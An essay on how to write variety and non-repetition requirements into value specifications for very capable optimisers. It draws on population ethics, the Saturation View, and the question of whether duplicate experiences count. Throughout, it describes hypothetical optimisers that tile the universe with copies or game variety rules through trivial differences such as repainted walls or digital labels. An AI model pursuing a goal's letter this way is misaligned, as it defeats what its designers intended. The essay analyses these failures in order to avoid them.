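# Building novelty, non-repetition and diversity requirements into value specifications

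## Why maximising a value tends to produce endless copies

A variety requirement is a part of a goal that ranks a world of many different good things above a world full of copies of one good thing. People write such requirements because many simple statements of value, when pursued with enough power, lead to the same thing being produced over and over. The subject draws on population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares worlds with different inhabitants, and on AI research about what goals one could safely give to a very capable machine.

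A *value specification* is an explicit statement of what an agent should count as better or worse, usually a function that takes an outcome and returns a number. "Add up all the pleasure in the world and subtract all the pain" is a value specification, and so is a formula with two hundred weighted terms. An *optimiser* is any agent or process that searches for the outcome with the highest number. It could be a computer program or a civilisation that settles galaxies with a single aim. The search is guided only by the number, so anything the author intended but left out of the formula affects the result only where it happens to raise that number.

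*Tiling* means using all available resources to make copies of one pattern because that pattern scores best per unit of resource. The standard example is *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resource. Carl Shulman introduced the word in a 2012 essay, according to the EA Forum wiki entry *Hedonium*. The related word *utilitronium* means whatever matter would score highest on a given goal. The Alignment Forum's *Utilitronium* gives the example of a machine that values only paperclips, for which utilitronium is paperclips.

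In a passage from *Superintelligence*, reproduced on the quotation page *Hedonium*, Nick Bostrom describes how an AI with pleasure as its final goal might proceed. It turns matter into computing hardware and runs digital minds in states of euphoria. To save resources, it leaves out every mental faculty that pleasure does not strictly need, such as memory, and perhaps simulates only reward circuitry. The optimiser therefore strips the pattern down before copying it, and the copies retain little of what most people would recognise as a happy life.

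Human societies have never faced a straightforward choice between variety and total welfare (welfare is how good a life is for the one living it), because attempts to enforce uniformity have tended to make people worse off too. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that digital minds would change this. A civilisation that could build them could search for unusually efficient designs, then run enormous numbers of perfect copies of the best one. The draft calls the result a *monoculture*, a world made up almost wholly of copies of one kind of life or experience.

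### A worked example

Suppose an optimiser has 100 units of resource and knows 100 good patterns. Pattern A yields 1.01 units of value for each unit of resource. The other 99 patterns, all different from A and from one another, yield 1.00 each. The specification is the plain total: if x₁ is the amount of resource that goes to A, and x₂ to x₁₀₀ are the amounts that go to the others, the score is

1.01·x₁ + 1.00·(x₂ + x₃ + … + x₁₀₀), where all the x's add up to 100.

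If each pattern starts with one unit, the score is 1.01 + 99 = 100.01. Moving a unit from any other pattern to A raises the score by 0.01. Every further move adds the same amount, because A's third unit yields exactly as much as its first. The optimiser therefore keeps moving units until A holds all 100 and the score is 101. This eliminates 99 kinds of good for a gain of 0.99, just under 1%.

A would take everything however small its lead. With a yield of 1.0001 it would still do so, for a gain of about a hundredth of one percent. Only an exact tie allows a mixture, and even then the formula doesn't favour one. The outcome is also very sensitive to error. If the estimated yields are off by 0.02 in either direction, the pattern that fills the world may not be the best one, and the specification provides no fallback.

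Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it is to reach a near-best future, generalises the example. It calls a moral view linear when the maximum value obtainable from resources is proportional to the amount of resources. On such views, at a large enough scale, each parcel of space and time adds to the total independently of the others. Some arrangement of a parcel must then be the most "value-efficient", and the best possible outcome repeats it as many times as resources allow. The essay's candidates for this arrangement range from a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube to a whole planet over an entire epoch. Each copy of the planet could contain a great deal of variety, but the universe would still be filled with copies.

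Variety sacrifices little value if A leads by only 1%, but the lead may well be much larger. Forethought argues that the distribution of value per unit of resources is probably fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses of resources produce far more value than nearly all the rest. Part of the evidence is a preliminary survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second. This is weak evidence, since respondents rated remembered intensity and nobody measured the resources needed to produce the experiences. But if the conclusion is right, and A yields 2.00 where the others yield 1.00, then putting one unit into each pattern yields 101 in total, compared with 200 for a world of A alone. Variety would then mean giving up about half the total value, and a requirement written with the 1% case in mind could be far too weak to secure it.

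Using average welfare or equality as the measure instead of total welfare does not protect variety either. If every life in a world of many different and very good lives were replaced with a copy of the best one, total and average welfare would both rise and inequality would disappear. A specification based only on how well off everyone is, and not on what their lives are like, cannot account for the lost variety.

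Putting a ceiling on total value doesn't help either. Some philosophers favour bounded views, on which a world's value rises ever more slowly towards a maximum. But any function that always rises with the total ranks outcomes in the same order as the total does, so 101 still beats 100.01. Close to the ceiling, the advantage of the copies shrinks to almost nothing, and a person might ignore it, but an optimiser still chooses the higher value.

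### Why a longer list of values is not enough

A natural reply is that pleasure was too simple a goal. Many writers on AI hold that human values are too complex for any short rule to capture. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* states that an AI would need a large amount of information in its utility function to act well without consulting humans any further. It doesn't necessarily follow that a rich enough list of values would produce a rich world, but Alignment Forum makes roughly that inference, claiming that for more complex values no homogeneous organisation of matter is optimal.

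The inference fails, as a thought experiment shows. Imagine an alien who has all the values of a typical human but also wants to fill the universe with hedonium, and cares about this orders of magnitude more than about everything else together. While that wish is out of reach, he lives much as anyone does, with friends, books and arguments about politics. Then he hands his values to a superintelligent machine that can grant the wish, and the universe becomes nearly uniform, even though his values were at least as complex as any human's. A specification with many terms can still have one best pattern, and an optimiser copies that pattern just as it copied A.

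Real people do not have the alien's obsession, but their values may produce a similar result. Most of what a person wants, such as good friends, a comfortable home and the respect of their neighbours, takes only a tiny fraction of a galaxy's resources to satisfy. A few values, most obviously total pleasure, may always benefit from more. Suppose nine of someone's ten values are fully satisfied once they have a planet to themselves, while fulfilment of the tenth keeps growing in proportion to resources. Forethought puts the number of galaxies within reach at 20 billion. Nearly all of that goes to the tenth value, and if one pattern serves that value best, the outcome is one varied planet and copies of the pattern almost everywhere else.

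How bad this is depends on what the person wanted. Someone who cared about variety only in their own surroundings has lost nothing, and could give the machine a much shorter list and lose little. It is an open question whether human values divide this way. A person with perfect knowledge of their own preferences could settle it for themselves, but nobody has such knowledge.

The argument also assumes that the score is a sum of the separate values. Suppose a specification weights pleasure, friendship and knowledge at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a unit of each takes 4, 1 and 2 units of resource to produce. If the score is the weighted sum, a unit of resource adds 0.15 points through pleasure, 0.30 through friendship or 0.05 through knowledge, so the best plan puts all 100 available units into friendship. If the score is instead a product, with the weights as exponents, that plan scores zero because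 it produces no pleasure or knowledge. The best plan then puts 60 units into pleasure, 30 into friendship and 10 into knowledge.

A Forethought essay suggests that the value of the future may work like multiplying several factors together, including diversity, happiness and autonomy. A future of happy and free clones would then fall far short of ideal. In one of the essay's examples, five factors score between 0.87 and 0.99 and a sixth scores 0.03. Their average is 0.78, but their product is about 0.02.

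A product guarantees that everything on the list is present, but not that there is variety within any item, since 30 units of friendship can be whichever friendship takes the fewest resources, repeated 30 times. And if the specification applies the product to each settlement of 100 units and then adds up the settlements, the same 60/30/10 recipe is best in each, which brings back tiling with a more elaborate tile. Adding diversity to the list, as Forethought does, is the right kind of move, but the author must still define diversity. An older wiki page, LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, makes the related point that a goal that includes everything except novelty might yield people who replay one best experience for ever.

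### Simple goals and complicated worlds

Some argue the opposite, that a simple goal can produce a very complicated world. Leaving as many offspring as possible is a very simple goal, and it led to life on Earth. The aim of winning at Go has led to intricate Go-playing programs. On this view, even someone who wanted to maximise hedonium would fill the universe with complexity, because the project would require interstellar travel, fusion power, stellar engineering and perhaps victory over rival civilisations.

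One answer to this relies on a technical sense of complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given a finite set of possible outcomes and a scoring function, a short program can check every outcome in turn and print the highest scorer. So the complexity of that outcome is at most the complexity of the set, plus that of the scoring function, plus a constant. If the set and the goal are both simple, the best outcome is simple too, however intricate it looks. This holds only for an exact search that breaks ties by a fixed rule. A real civilisation would arrive at one of many acceptable outcomes by a route full of accidents, and a full description of that particular outcome could be very long. (In the same way, "find a number whose sine is zero" is a simple problem, and most of its infinitely many solutions are enormous numbers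 with no short description.)

A second answer matters more to someone writing a specification. The starships and reactors are only a means to hedonium, so a hedonium enthusiast who could fill the universe with it by pressing a button would build none of them. An optimiser keeps complicated machinery only while it raises the score, and few people value that sort of complexity for its own sake. An author who hopes that a simple goal will produce variety as a by-product is relying on there being no shortcut, even though the optimiser will be searching for one.

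### Three remedies, and cheap variation

If neither a longer list nor good luck is enough, the specification has to mention variety. There are three main ways to do this. A preference for novelty adds value to an experience or discovery that is new to the one who has it. A diversity score is a single number, added to the total, that measures how varied a whole population is. Falling value for repetitions makes each further instance of a type worth less than the one before, as in Forethought's Saturation View, where value levels off as similar experiences accumulate.

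All three are vulnerable to *trivial variation*, meaning differences that satisfy a variety requirement using few resources but add nothing its author wanted. In the example with 100 patterns, the author might add a rule that no two lives may be identical, hoping for one unit in each pattern and a score of 100.01. The optimiser instead makes 100 copies of A and paints the bedroom wall a slightly different shade in each. If the painting lowers the score by 0.001 per copy, the total is 100.9 and the rule is satisfied. The other remedies fail in the same way if they treat each shade as a different type, because a new shade is new to whoever sees it, raises the diversity score, and lets a repetition count as a first instance.

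MacAskill's draft refers to "variety worth having", and a formula needs some way to distinguish that from trivial variety, such as different wall paint. Requiring more differences works only up to a point. Suppose the rule requires ten differences between any two lives. Ten trivial changes, each lowering the value by 0.001, lower it by 0.01 in total, which brings the repainted copies of A down to 1.00, level with the other 99 patterns. An eleventh required difference would tip the choice towards real variety. The threshold is this low only because A's lead is small. If A yields 2.00, the rule has to require more than a thousand differences before the optimiser chooses real variety over repainted copies.

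## Deciding whether variety is valuable in itself or only as a means

An author has to settle why they want variety before writing any formula, because the reason determines where variety belongs in the specification. Philosophers call something intrinsically valuable if it is good "in itself" or "for its own sake" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, 2002), and extrinsically valuable if it is valuable in any other way.

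Write w₁, w₂ and so on for the welfare of each life, and D for the population's diversity score. The options are then roughly these:

- Variety is only a means to welfare. The value of a world is w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ, with no term for variety. A capable optimiser will produce variety wherever it raises welfare, and a separate term would only make it produce variety where it doesn't.
- People want variety within their own lives. The value is the same sum, but each w is higher when that life is more varied.
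- Variety is good in itself. The value is w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ + D, or some other formula in which a varied world can score higher although nobody in it is better off.

The second and third options are easy to confuse. One reader of Forethought's newsletter imagines a "master of all trades" whose life includes friendship, romance, sport, scholarship, art and every other major kind of good experience. If variety counts only within lives, an optimiser could copy this life endlessly, and the resulting universe would never contain, for example, a painter who lives like a monk and spends decades on one narrow style. If a specification's author thinks such a universe is missing something, the specification needs a term for the world as a whole; otherwise, it can treat variety as just a part of welfare.

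### Two worlds and two principles

MacAskill, who developed the Saturation View with Christian Tarsney, compares two imaginary worlds in Forethought's draft on the view. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives, and hardly any two of them are alike in body, personality, interests or achievements. The best lives are only modestly better than the worst. Homogeneity has the same number of people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety, with the same life history. MacAskill thinks Variety is better and expects most people to agree.

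Two widely accepted principles together imply the opposite. Under *Pareto*, one world is better than another if both contain the same people, someone is better off in the first, and everyone else is at least as well off. Under *Anonymity*, two worlds are equally good if they contain the same number of people at each level of welfare. One version of Variety has three inhabitants: a gardener with welfare 8, a composer with 9 and a sailor with 10.

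1. Raise the gardener and the composer to 10 while leaving the character of their lives alone. Call the result Variety*. Two people have gained and nobody has lost, so by Pareto, Variety* is better than Variety.
2. Now take Homogeneity, which contains three copies of the sailor, each with welfare 10. Both Variety* and Homogeneity have three people at level 10, so by Anonymity they are equally good.
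3. Variety* is better than Variety, and Homogeneity is exactly as good as Variety*. So Homogeneity is better than Variety.

The derivation doesn't depend on how a view adds up welfare, so it applies to any view that accepts both principles. Someone who prefers Variety has no reason to object to the first step, since the gardener still gardens and the composer still composes. The variety disappears in the second step, which relies on Anonymity, so rejecting Anonymity is enough to block this argument.

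Pareto creates a separate problem when the same three people all live the sailor's life at welfare 10. The gardener and the composer gain and the sailor loses nothing, so Pareto ranks this uniform world higher even without Anonymity. Forethought's draft therefore restricts both principles to worlds that match in their *types*, meaning the qualitative kinds of life or experience.

Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, reaches nearly the same restriction. He defends heteric welfarism, the view that diversity of subjective experience makes a world better, as do total well-being and its fair distribution. He points out that if variety may never outweigh even a tiny gain in someone's welfare, it can only break ties. Exact ties almost never occur, so for an optimiser this is close to having no variety requirement. An author who wants variety for its own sake has to accept that it will sometimes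 leave someone worse off.

Livermore still ties all value to beings that have experiences. G. E. Moore, an early twentieth-century philosopher, thought that a beautiful world with nobody in it would be better than an ugly one with nobody in it. Livermore sees no moral difference between them. On his view, a requirement should reward differences in what beings experience. Variety among rocks, genomes or unvisited planets counts only if it leads to differences in experience.

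### Is variety only a means?

One of MacAskill's two possible explanations for the preference for Variety is that variety promotes exploration and learning, and people mistake this usefulness for value in itself. A reader of Forethought's newsletter adds that diverse societies produce more new ideas and are less likely to get stuck in a bad arrangement. These benefits are reason enough for a total-welfare optimiser to maintain variety, but only until it has compared the possible designs for a mind and knows which is best. Authors can test whether they value variety in itself by asking whether they would still want it when there was nothing useful left to discover.

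Livermore uses a thought experiment to separate the value of variety in itself from its value as a means. A society is sending ships to other stars, each carrying frozen embryos that will found a colony of about a million people. Under the Identical Plan, every ship carries twins of the same million embryos, which is easier and allows many more colonies. Under the Unique Plan, there are fewer ships, and each founding population is genetically different. Different populations are better insurance against unforeseen dangers, so Livermore stipulates that the extra colonies more than make up for this. Colonists might also think less of their own projects if they knew that near-copies of themselves were pursuing the same ones elsewhere, so he stipulates that they don't mind. Total well-being is then higher under the Identical Plan, so anyone who still prefers the Unique Plan has some reason other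 than total well-being.

That is a better test than asking people whether they like variety, but it relies on readers judging the case as stipulated. No one has met a person who is incapable of being bothered by repetition, and it's hard to imagine a million such people without also imagining that they are bored. I don't think further stipulations could remove this doubt, since readers could fail to take those in too.

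The other explanation is that people are unsure what is valuable, and a varied future is more likely to contain at least some of it. This is a reason to hedge, and it complicates the advice to write no term for variety. Suppose an optimiser has 100 units of resources and assigns a 51% chance to only bliss having value and a 49% chance to only understanding having value. If value is proportional to the amount of the real good, putting everything into bliss has an expected value of 51 and an even split has 50, so the optimiser doesn't hedge. If value instead rises with the square root of that amount, putting everything into bliss yields 0.51 × 10 = 5.1 and an even split yields about 7.07. The best plan is then roughly 52 units of bliss and 48 of understanding.

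So an author who wants variety as a hedge has to change the specification, by making value level off as the total rises and by specifying what the optimiser should be uncertain about. Levelling off made no difference in the example of the 100 patterns because there was no uncertainty about the yields. The protection also ends if the optimiser becomes certain that only bliss matters, because it then moves everything into bliss. MacAskill accepts that variety is useful and that hedging is sometimes right, but Homogeneity still seems worse to him after allowing for both.

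### Arguments that variety is good in itself

In his first argument, MacAskill asks the reader to imagine a moment of love or insight so wonderful that people would give up years of ordinary happiness for it. Another moment is very slightly better and takes the same resources to produce, so the world consists of that moment, relived almost endlessly, and the first never happens. MacAskill considers this a tremendous loss. A commenter on *The saturation view some responses* replies that the feeling of loss could come from the usefulness of new experiences. The commenter would take the better moment if offered a choice between the two with no memory of having had either.

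The intuition that variety is good has a long history. The principle of plenitude holds that the universe contains every possible form of existence. The historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy traced it to Plato, and later thinkers used it to explain why a perfectly good God would create so many kinds of being instead of only the best. But an all-powerful creator can make worms without making fewer angels, whereas an optimiser with 100 units of resource can make a second kind of life only by making less of the first. The tradition therefore supports the claim that variety is good but offers little help in deciding how much welfare to give up for it.

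The second argument starts from a single life. MacAskill thinks that most people, given an extraordinarily long life, would choose a range of wonderful experiences over one perfect experience repeated, even if they were guaranteed never to be bored. Some utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one a person would choose if they had to live everybody's life. On that view, if that person would want variety, the world should have it too.

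A comment on *Population ethics and the value of variety* describes a formal version called Live Every Life Once, under which a planner should choose as if they were going to live every life in a society, one after another. Let v be the value that a self-interested person places on a stretch of life. If v(a followed by b) always equals v(a) + v(b), the principle agrees with total utilitarianism. If repeating an experience adds less value than having it the first time, so v(a followed by a) is less than 2·v(a), the principle favours differences between people, and it is better for Alice and Bob to read different books than the same one.

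The same reasoning can favour sameness, a point also made in the comment. Many people want some things, such as their religious practice, to stay constant throughout their lives. If Alice would rather keep one faith for eighty years than try eight, by this principle it is better for Alice and Bob to share a faith. An author therefore cannot derive a general preference for variety from this argument. They would have to consider each feature of a life separately, and would end up rewarding difference in some and uniformity in others.

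Memory is a further difficulty, because separate people don't remember each other's lives. They are more like someone who loses their memory between experiences. In the essay's examples, eating the same ice cream twice with amnesia in between seems about twice as good as eating it once, but a musician who writes a song, forgets it and writes it again seems to have suffered something dreadful. This suggests that the argument supports variety in what people create better than variety in their simple pleasures.

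MacAskill's third argument is that first instances seem special. Michelangelo's *David* had more value than any replica, and reaching the South Pole for the first time was a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth. Perhaps the same is true of lives and experiences. But in these examples people also admire the sculptor's skill and the explorers' courage in going where nobody had a map, and being first looks less impressive without them. A polar bear that crosses the ice by a route no bear has taken before has done something new, but few people would think the world better for it. If the first instance of something has value, that value must depend on what kind of thing it is, and a specification would have to say which kinds count.

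The last argument is that valuing variety helps with a problem in population ethics. Total utilitarianism implies what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any flourishing population, some vastly larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better. One way to reach this conclusion is to add people whose lives are barely worth living, then even out everyone's welfare while raising the average, and repeat. If variety matters, evening out welfare can make a world worse by replacing many kinds of life with a few.

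Valuing variety avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only if barely good lives cannot be as diverse as excellent ones. Forethought's draft assumes that barely good lives can realise only a limited part of the possible value, and defends this partly on the ground that denying it would lead to a repugnant conclusion. Livermore accepts that a big enough and varied enough world of barely good lives could be best, and doubts that this is so repugnant. Avoiding the conclusion is a reason to explore variety only for philosophers who already dislike the total view.

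*Value Holism* (Chappell 2011) defends the more general position that what a part adds to a whole depends on the other parts, both for moments in a life and for lives in a world. Laughter, for example, is good, but not at a funeral. Chappell's diversity principle holds that things count for less the less distinct they are. He asks readers to imagine being a digital person about to be copied into 100 futures, of which 95 will run the same program and the other five will each be different. Would they rather improve the program that the 95 share, or the five others? Choosing the five shows a strong commitment to the principle, but Chappell doesn't think the answer is obvious.

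### Is variety already part of welfare?

Some critics think that Variety seems better only because its inhabitants would be better off. In the three-person example, the sailor's welfare of 10 might depend on her friendships with the gardener and the composer. Neither exists in Homogeneity, so each copy's belief that she has these friends is false. If real relationships are part of welfare, copying the sailor doesn't reproduce her welfare of 10. Telling the copies the truth doesn't obviously help, since they would still live only among duplicates of themselves.

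Counting relationships and variety as part of welfare would rule out a universe of identical individuals without a separate term for variety, but it wouldn't rule out identical communities. A reader's comment on MacAskill's replies to critics of the Forethought draft makes this point, and adds that copying an improved Earth repeatedly is not obviously worse than a more diverse universe. Specification writers who agree can define welfare this way and accept the copied Earths.

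Valuing variety only because people want it leaves a loophole. Livermore notes that people may prefer to live in a diverse world, and that satisfying this preference contributes to their well-being. But an optimiser that decides who will exist can also decide what they will want. If making people who are content with repetition takes fewer resources than providing variety for people who crave it, the optimiser will make contented people. Whether that is a failure depends on why the specification's writer wanted variety. It isn't one if they wanted it only for the sake of people who desire it.

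A value specification that counts variety as part of welfare and again as part of the value of the world may count the same benefit twice. Suppose a varied life has a welfare of 10, of which 2 comes from the pleasure of novelty, and a repetitive life has a welfare of 11, so the repetitive life is better by one point. If someone writing the specification adds 2 more points because novelty is enjoyable, the varied life scores 12 and wrongly ranks higher, because the 10 already included that enjoyment. This objection doesn't refute the view that variety has value beyond anyone's enjoyment of it, but people who hold that view need to explain what the extra points are for.

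### The objection that nobody benefits

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks it obvious that Homogeneity is better. He argues that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes the universe more varied, but makes some particular person's life worse and nobody else's better. He cites a remark from Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* that the question about a utopia is how good it is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

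In a simpler case that isolates the disagreement, two beings live in sealed rooms and will never learn of each other. In one world, the first has an hour's foot massage while the second eats a wonderful meal. In the other, both eat the meal. All of these experiences are equally good, so neither being has any reason to prefer either world. Yet anyone who values variety in itself has to rank the first world higher. (On the Saturation View the gap would be tiny, because a second copy counts for almost as much as the first.) No one sees into both rooms, so no one enjoys the contrast. If the massage is slightly less pleasant than the meal, choosing the first world for its variety leaves the first being worse off without benefiting anyone.

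MacAskill replies that the value of variety was always a claim about the pattern of value in a world, not about what each person gets. A strict ban on such claims would also exclude any value that nature, art or knowledge has apart from welfare, but a critic may be happy to exclude that too.

A more uncomfortable reply is that nobody experiences a sum either. A total utilitarian says that five happy people are better than three, though no being feels the total. Critics can answer that a sum at least consists of welfare that somebody feels, and that it counts each person's welfare the same whatever happens elsewhere, whereas a variety term changes how much a joy counts based on its relation to other experiences, and nobody feels that relation.

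Inequality is harder for critics to explain. Suppose the two beings are back in their rooms, with welfare levels of 2 and 10 in one world and 6 and 6 in the other. Many people prefer the second world, although the total is the same and neither being can notice the inequality. Livermore relies on the comparison between equality and diversity, since both are visible only from the point of view of the whole. The critic can reply that a gain matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Taking the square root of each welfare level before adding gives about 4.58 for the first world and 4.90 for the second, and no one's contribution depends on anyone else's. Variety can't be handled this way, because whether a life is a repetition always depends on other lives. The comparison therefore works best against people who think inequality is bad in itself.

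MacAskill also returns to the case of a single life. A person who chooses varied experiences over endless repetition of the best one makes some moments worse than they could have been, and nobody thinks this wrongs those moments. But the person who has the worse moments also has the rest of the life, whereas in the sealed rooms no one has both the massage and the meal. MacAskill suggests treating all beings as if they were parts of one collective person, which would remove this difference, but many of his critics reject that assumption.

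Chappell answers that total utilitarians need impersonal reasons too. They think failing to create a larger happy population makes the world worse, but they cannot say it harms anyone, because the people who would have benefited never existed. How well this works against Thornley depends on whether the same people exist in both worlds. If Variety and Homogeneity have different inhabitants, choosing Variety harms no particular person, and Chappell's answer applies. If the inhabitants are the same, someone is worse off under Variety, and a total utilitarian can object without appealing to impersonal reasons.

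In one of Livermore's cases, a scarce medicine can save either members of a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, uniform one. Valuing diversity favours the small group, but Livermore allows that equal respect may be important enough to override this. In a similar case, the scarce resource is a fertility treatment, so the choice mainly affects who will exist, and he thinks there is a better case for favouring diversity. Someone writing a value specification could follow him by letting variety influence which lives an optimiser creates, but not how it treats people who are already alive.

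### Writing a term while unsure

An author who finds none of this conclusive can still estimate how much value a mistake would lose. In the example of the 100 patterns, choosing variety gives up 0.99 points. Suppose the varied world deserves another 20 points if variety is good in itself. Then a 5% chance that it is good in itself would justify choosing variety, since 5% of 20 is 1. This makes the large assumption that welfare and variety can be measured on one scale. The result also depends heavily on how far ahead the best pattern is. If pattern A yields 2.00, choosing variety gives up 99 points, and the extra 20 would not make up for that even if the author were certain that variety is good in itself.

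## Deciding what counts as a repetition

Any rule that discounts repetitions needs a test for when two value-bearers are of the same type. A *value-bearer* is whatever the specification counts individually, such as a life or a single experience. The test could be exact identity, so that only perfect copies are repetitions. It could also sort value-bearers into classes and treat all members of a class as the same, or measure how alike any two of them are. Exact identity seems the natural place to start. On one view, discounting perfect copies doesn't require a special rule, because a perfect copy of an experience adds nothing to the world.

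### Whether an exact copy adds anything

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, imagines two brains that match down to the last atom. Either would produce a conscious experience if the other did not exist. *Duplication* is the thesis that together they produce two experiences, which feel exactly alike. *Unification* is the thesis that there is only one experience, and two brains happen to produce it. (Whether there are one or two persons is a separate question, which Bostrom sets aside.)

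If Unification is true, a trillion perfect copies of a blissful mind contain no more pleasure than one does. An optimiser that maximises total pleasure would not increase the total by making a second copy, so its specification seems to need no separate rule against tiling.

Bostrom argues for Duplication, partly on ethical grounds. Under Unification, copying a brain that is in severe pain adds no pain, so anyone who judges by pleasure and pain alone has no reason to object. Torturing a person would also add no pain if an exact match for the resulting brain state already existed somewhere. In an infinite universe, chance processes would produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever anyone did, so under Unification nobody could cause or prevent an experience.

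In a 2008 mailing-list reply, a contributor who signs as Bruno calls this last argument wishful thinking. He holds that ethics still matters even if all histories occur, because some are rarer than others. He has a point, since an unwelcome consequence doesn't show that a claim about the world is false.

Bostrom's argument from scientific evidence is harder to dismiss in this way. The radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin, but in a big enough universe a few observers will measure 3.1 by chance. Under Duplication, readings of 2.7 vastly outnumber readings of 3.1 if 2.7 is correct, so getting 2.7 is evidence that it is. Under Unification, each fully specific experience exists only once, so false readings are just as common as true ones, and a reading is no evidence either way. Anyone who accepts Unification therefore also can no longer rely on the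 astronomical evidence that the universe is big.

Unification also has the odd implication that a person's brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first enters a state no other brain has been in, and stop at 10:34. The only explicit defence of Unification that Bostrom found in print came from the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who imagined two identical brains on an operating table that swap matter piece by piece until each lies where the other was. Zuboff concluded that a person who began as one of them must have been on both sides of the table all along. Bostrom replies that there are two brains and two streams of experience at every stage, however one describes the swap.

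He also asks when one mind becomes two. In his example, a computer made of copper wires runs a conscious program. Someone slides a sheet of insulation lengthways through every wire and component, then pulls the halves apart. Bostrom argues that there are two minds once the insulation is in place, because from then on each half would compute independently if it received different inputs. Doubling each logic gate and rejoining the outputs creates no second mind, since a single gate is too simple to support experience. He argues that with unreliable components or partial parallelism, there can even be a fractional number of identical experiences. So a specification that gives credit for copies needs a rule for counting them. Otherwise an optimiser might keep splitting its existing minds instead of building new ones, until the wires were too thin to work.

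If Duplication is true, the protection against tiling disappears, but an author can still discount copies. A commenter on *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* asks whether people's preferences about copies come entirely from a full or partial belief in Unification, or also from the view that two identical streams of experience are not worth twice as much as one. An author can accept that ethical claim without accepting Unification, because it is compatible with there being two streams.

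### A copy with one thing changed

Even if Unification were true, it would not prevent tiling. Scott Alexander's short story "Answer to Job" (2015), reprinted in Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Powers, complete mental revision, ultraintelligence, posthumanity…*, shows why. Job asks God why this universe is not as happy and just as a perfect one that God has already made. God replies that two people whose experience is pure bliss are the same person, so a second perfect universe would add nobody. Job suggests changing one tiny detail, such as making the sun a cube. God answers that he has already made every permutation of the happy universe, and that he began making universes with some evil only after he ran out.

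In a later version, Unsong's *Chapter 71*, God distinguishes worlds of pure bliss by putting a giant Hebrew letter in the centre of each, and explains that after a million million such worlds he had to be more creative. He could easily have delayed this by using strings of letters, since the alphabet has 22 letters and nine-letter strings are enough for 1.2 trillion worlds.

God has unlimited resources, so he eventually creates worlds that differ in important ways, but an optimiser with limited resources would use them all on versions of bliss that differ only in their letters. In his replies to critics of the Forethought draft, MacAskill compares the story's view, which combines Unification with adding up welfare, to his own Saturation View. His example of a small change is a different shade on some object in the background.

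| What the optimiser creates | Value under Unification and the total view | Value under the Saturation View |
|---|---|---|
| The first life | Full value | Full value |
| An exact copy | Nothing | Almost as much as the first |
| A copy with one background shade changed | Essentially full value | Almost as much as the first |

Under Unification, repainting the object in a copied life adds as much value as a whole new life, because an exact copy is worth nothing and a slightly different one counts in full. Under the Saturation View, the repainting makes almost no difference. An exact copy and a *near-duplicate* (a value-bearer that differs from another only in ways that seem not to matter) both count for slightly less than the original, and both lose value in the same way as more of them accumulate. MacAskill considered basing his view on Unification, but then the best future would have been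 a huge number of almost identical lives, which is roughly what he was trying to avoid.

Any rule that discounts only exact copies has this loophole, whatever the author's reasons for the rule. Suppose exact copies add nothing to the score, and an optimiser has the resources for a trillion copies of the mind that scores highest. It can use a simple counter to give each copy a different label of 40 binary digits. There are 2⁴⁰ such labels, or about 1.1 trillion, so every copy's experience can be made formally distinct. If each mind takes 10¹⁵ bits to store, all the labels together take up less than a twentieth of the storage for one more mind. Each additional digit doubles the number of labels, and 266 digits are enough to give a different one to every atom in the observable universe, at the usual estimate of 10⁸⁰ atoms.

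Requiring that the mind notice the difference doesn't help much. If a mind can tell 1,000 shades of paint apart, there are 1,000⁴, or a trillion, ways to paint a room's four walls that would look different to it.

### Classes and their borders

An author could instead divide experiences into broad classes and count experiences in the same class as repetitions of each other. Wall colours would then make no difference, because all the painted rooms belong to the same class. MacAskill's remark that a type covers experiences that are not "meaningfully morally distinguishable" suggests something similar.

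Classes are difficult to use because they have borders. Suppose a specification divides experiences into calm and exciting at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Experiences at 0.499 and 0.501 then count as different types, while those at 0.501 and 0.999 count as repetitions of each other. An optimiser designed to produce one experience in each class with the least effort will place one just below 0.5 and the other just above it.

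Adding more features makes this worse. With 40 features, each split at 0.5, there are 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) classes, and they all meet at the point where every feature is 0.5. The optimiser can create one experience in each class, all within a thousandth of that point on every feature. These experiences would be nearly as alike as the painted rooms, but they would get a perfect score for coverage.

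Classes are still an improvement on exact identity, because if the best experience lies deep inside its class, the optimiser has to accept a worse one to cross the border. An author could put borders where experiences are not very good, but this requires knowing in advance where those places are.

Changing the number of classes trades one mistake for another. If all music is one class, a drum solo counts as a repetition of a string quartet. If every combination of key and tempo is its own class, the optimiser can play one tune in every key and have each version count as new. Putting two things in the same class whenever nobody can tell them apart doesn't avoid arbitrary borders either. Imagine 1,000 shades running from red to blue, each indistinguishable from the next. If every neighbouring pair shares a class, then red and blue share one too. Separating red from blue therefore requires a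 border between two shades that look the same.

### Degrees of likeness

A graded measure removes the borders by dropping the assumption that two things either are or are not of the same type. In Forethought's formal version, there is a distance between any two types, and an experience counts fully at its own type and progressively less at types further away, until at some limit it doesn't count at all. That limit is its *reach*. A simple rule of this kind, for a distance d and a reach R, is

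similarity = 1 − d/R when d is less than R, and 0 otherwise.

Let R be 1, and suppose repainting a wall moves an experience a distance of 0.001. The repainted version then has a similarity of 0.999 to the original, so it is 99.9% a repetition. The 1,000 shades are no longer a problem either, because each is almost the same as its neighbour, but the small distances add up, so red and blue can be far apart.

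The old problems could return if R is too small or if influence drops suddenly with distance. If R were only 0.0005, the repainted wall would lie beyond the reach of the original and count as completely new, which for most purposes is exact identity again. Forethought's conditions require only that the influence of an experience never rises with distance, so they permit a function with a sudden drop, which would recreate a border.

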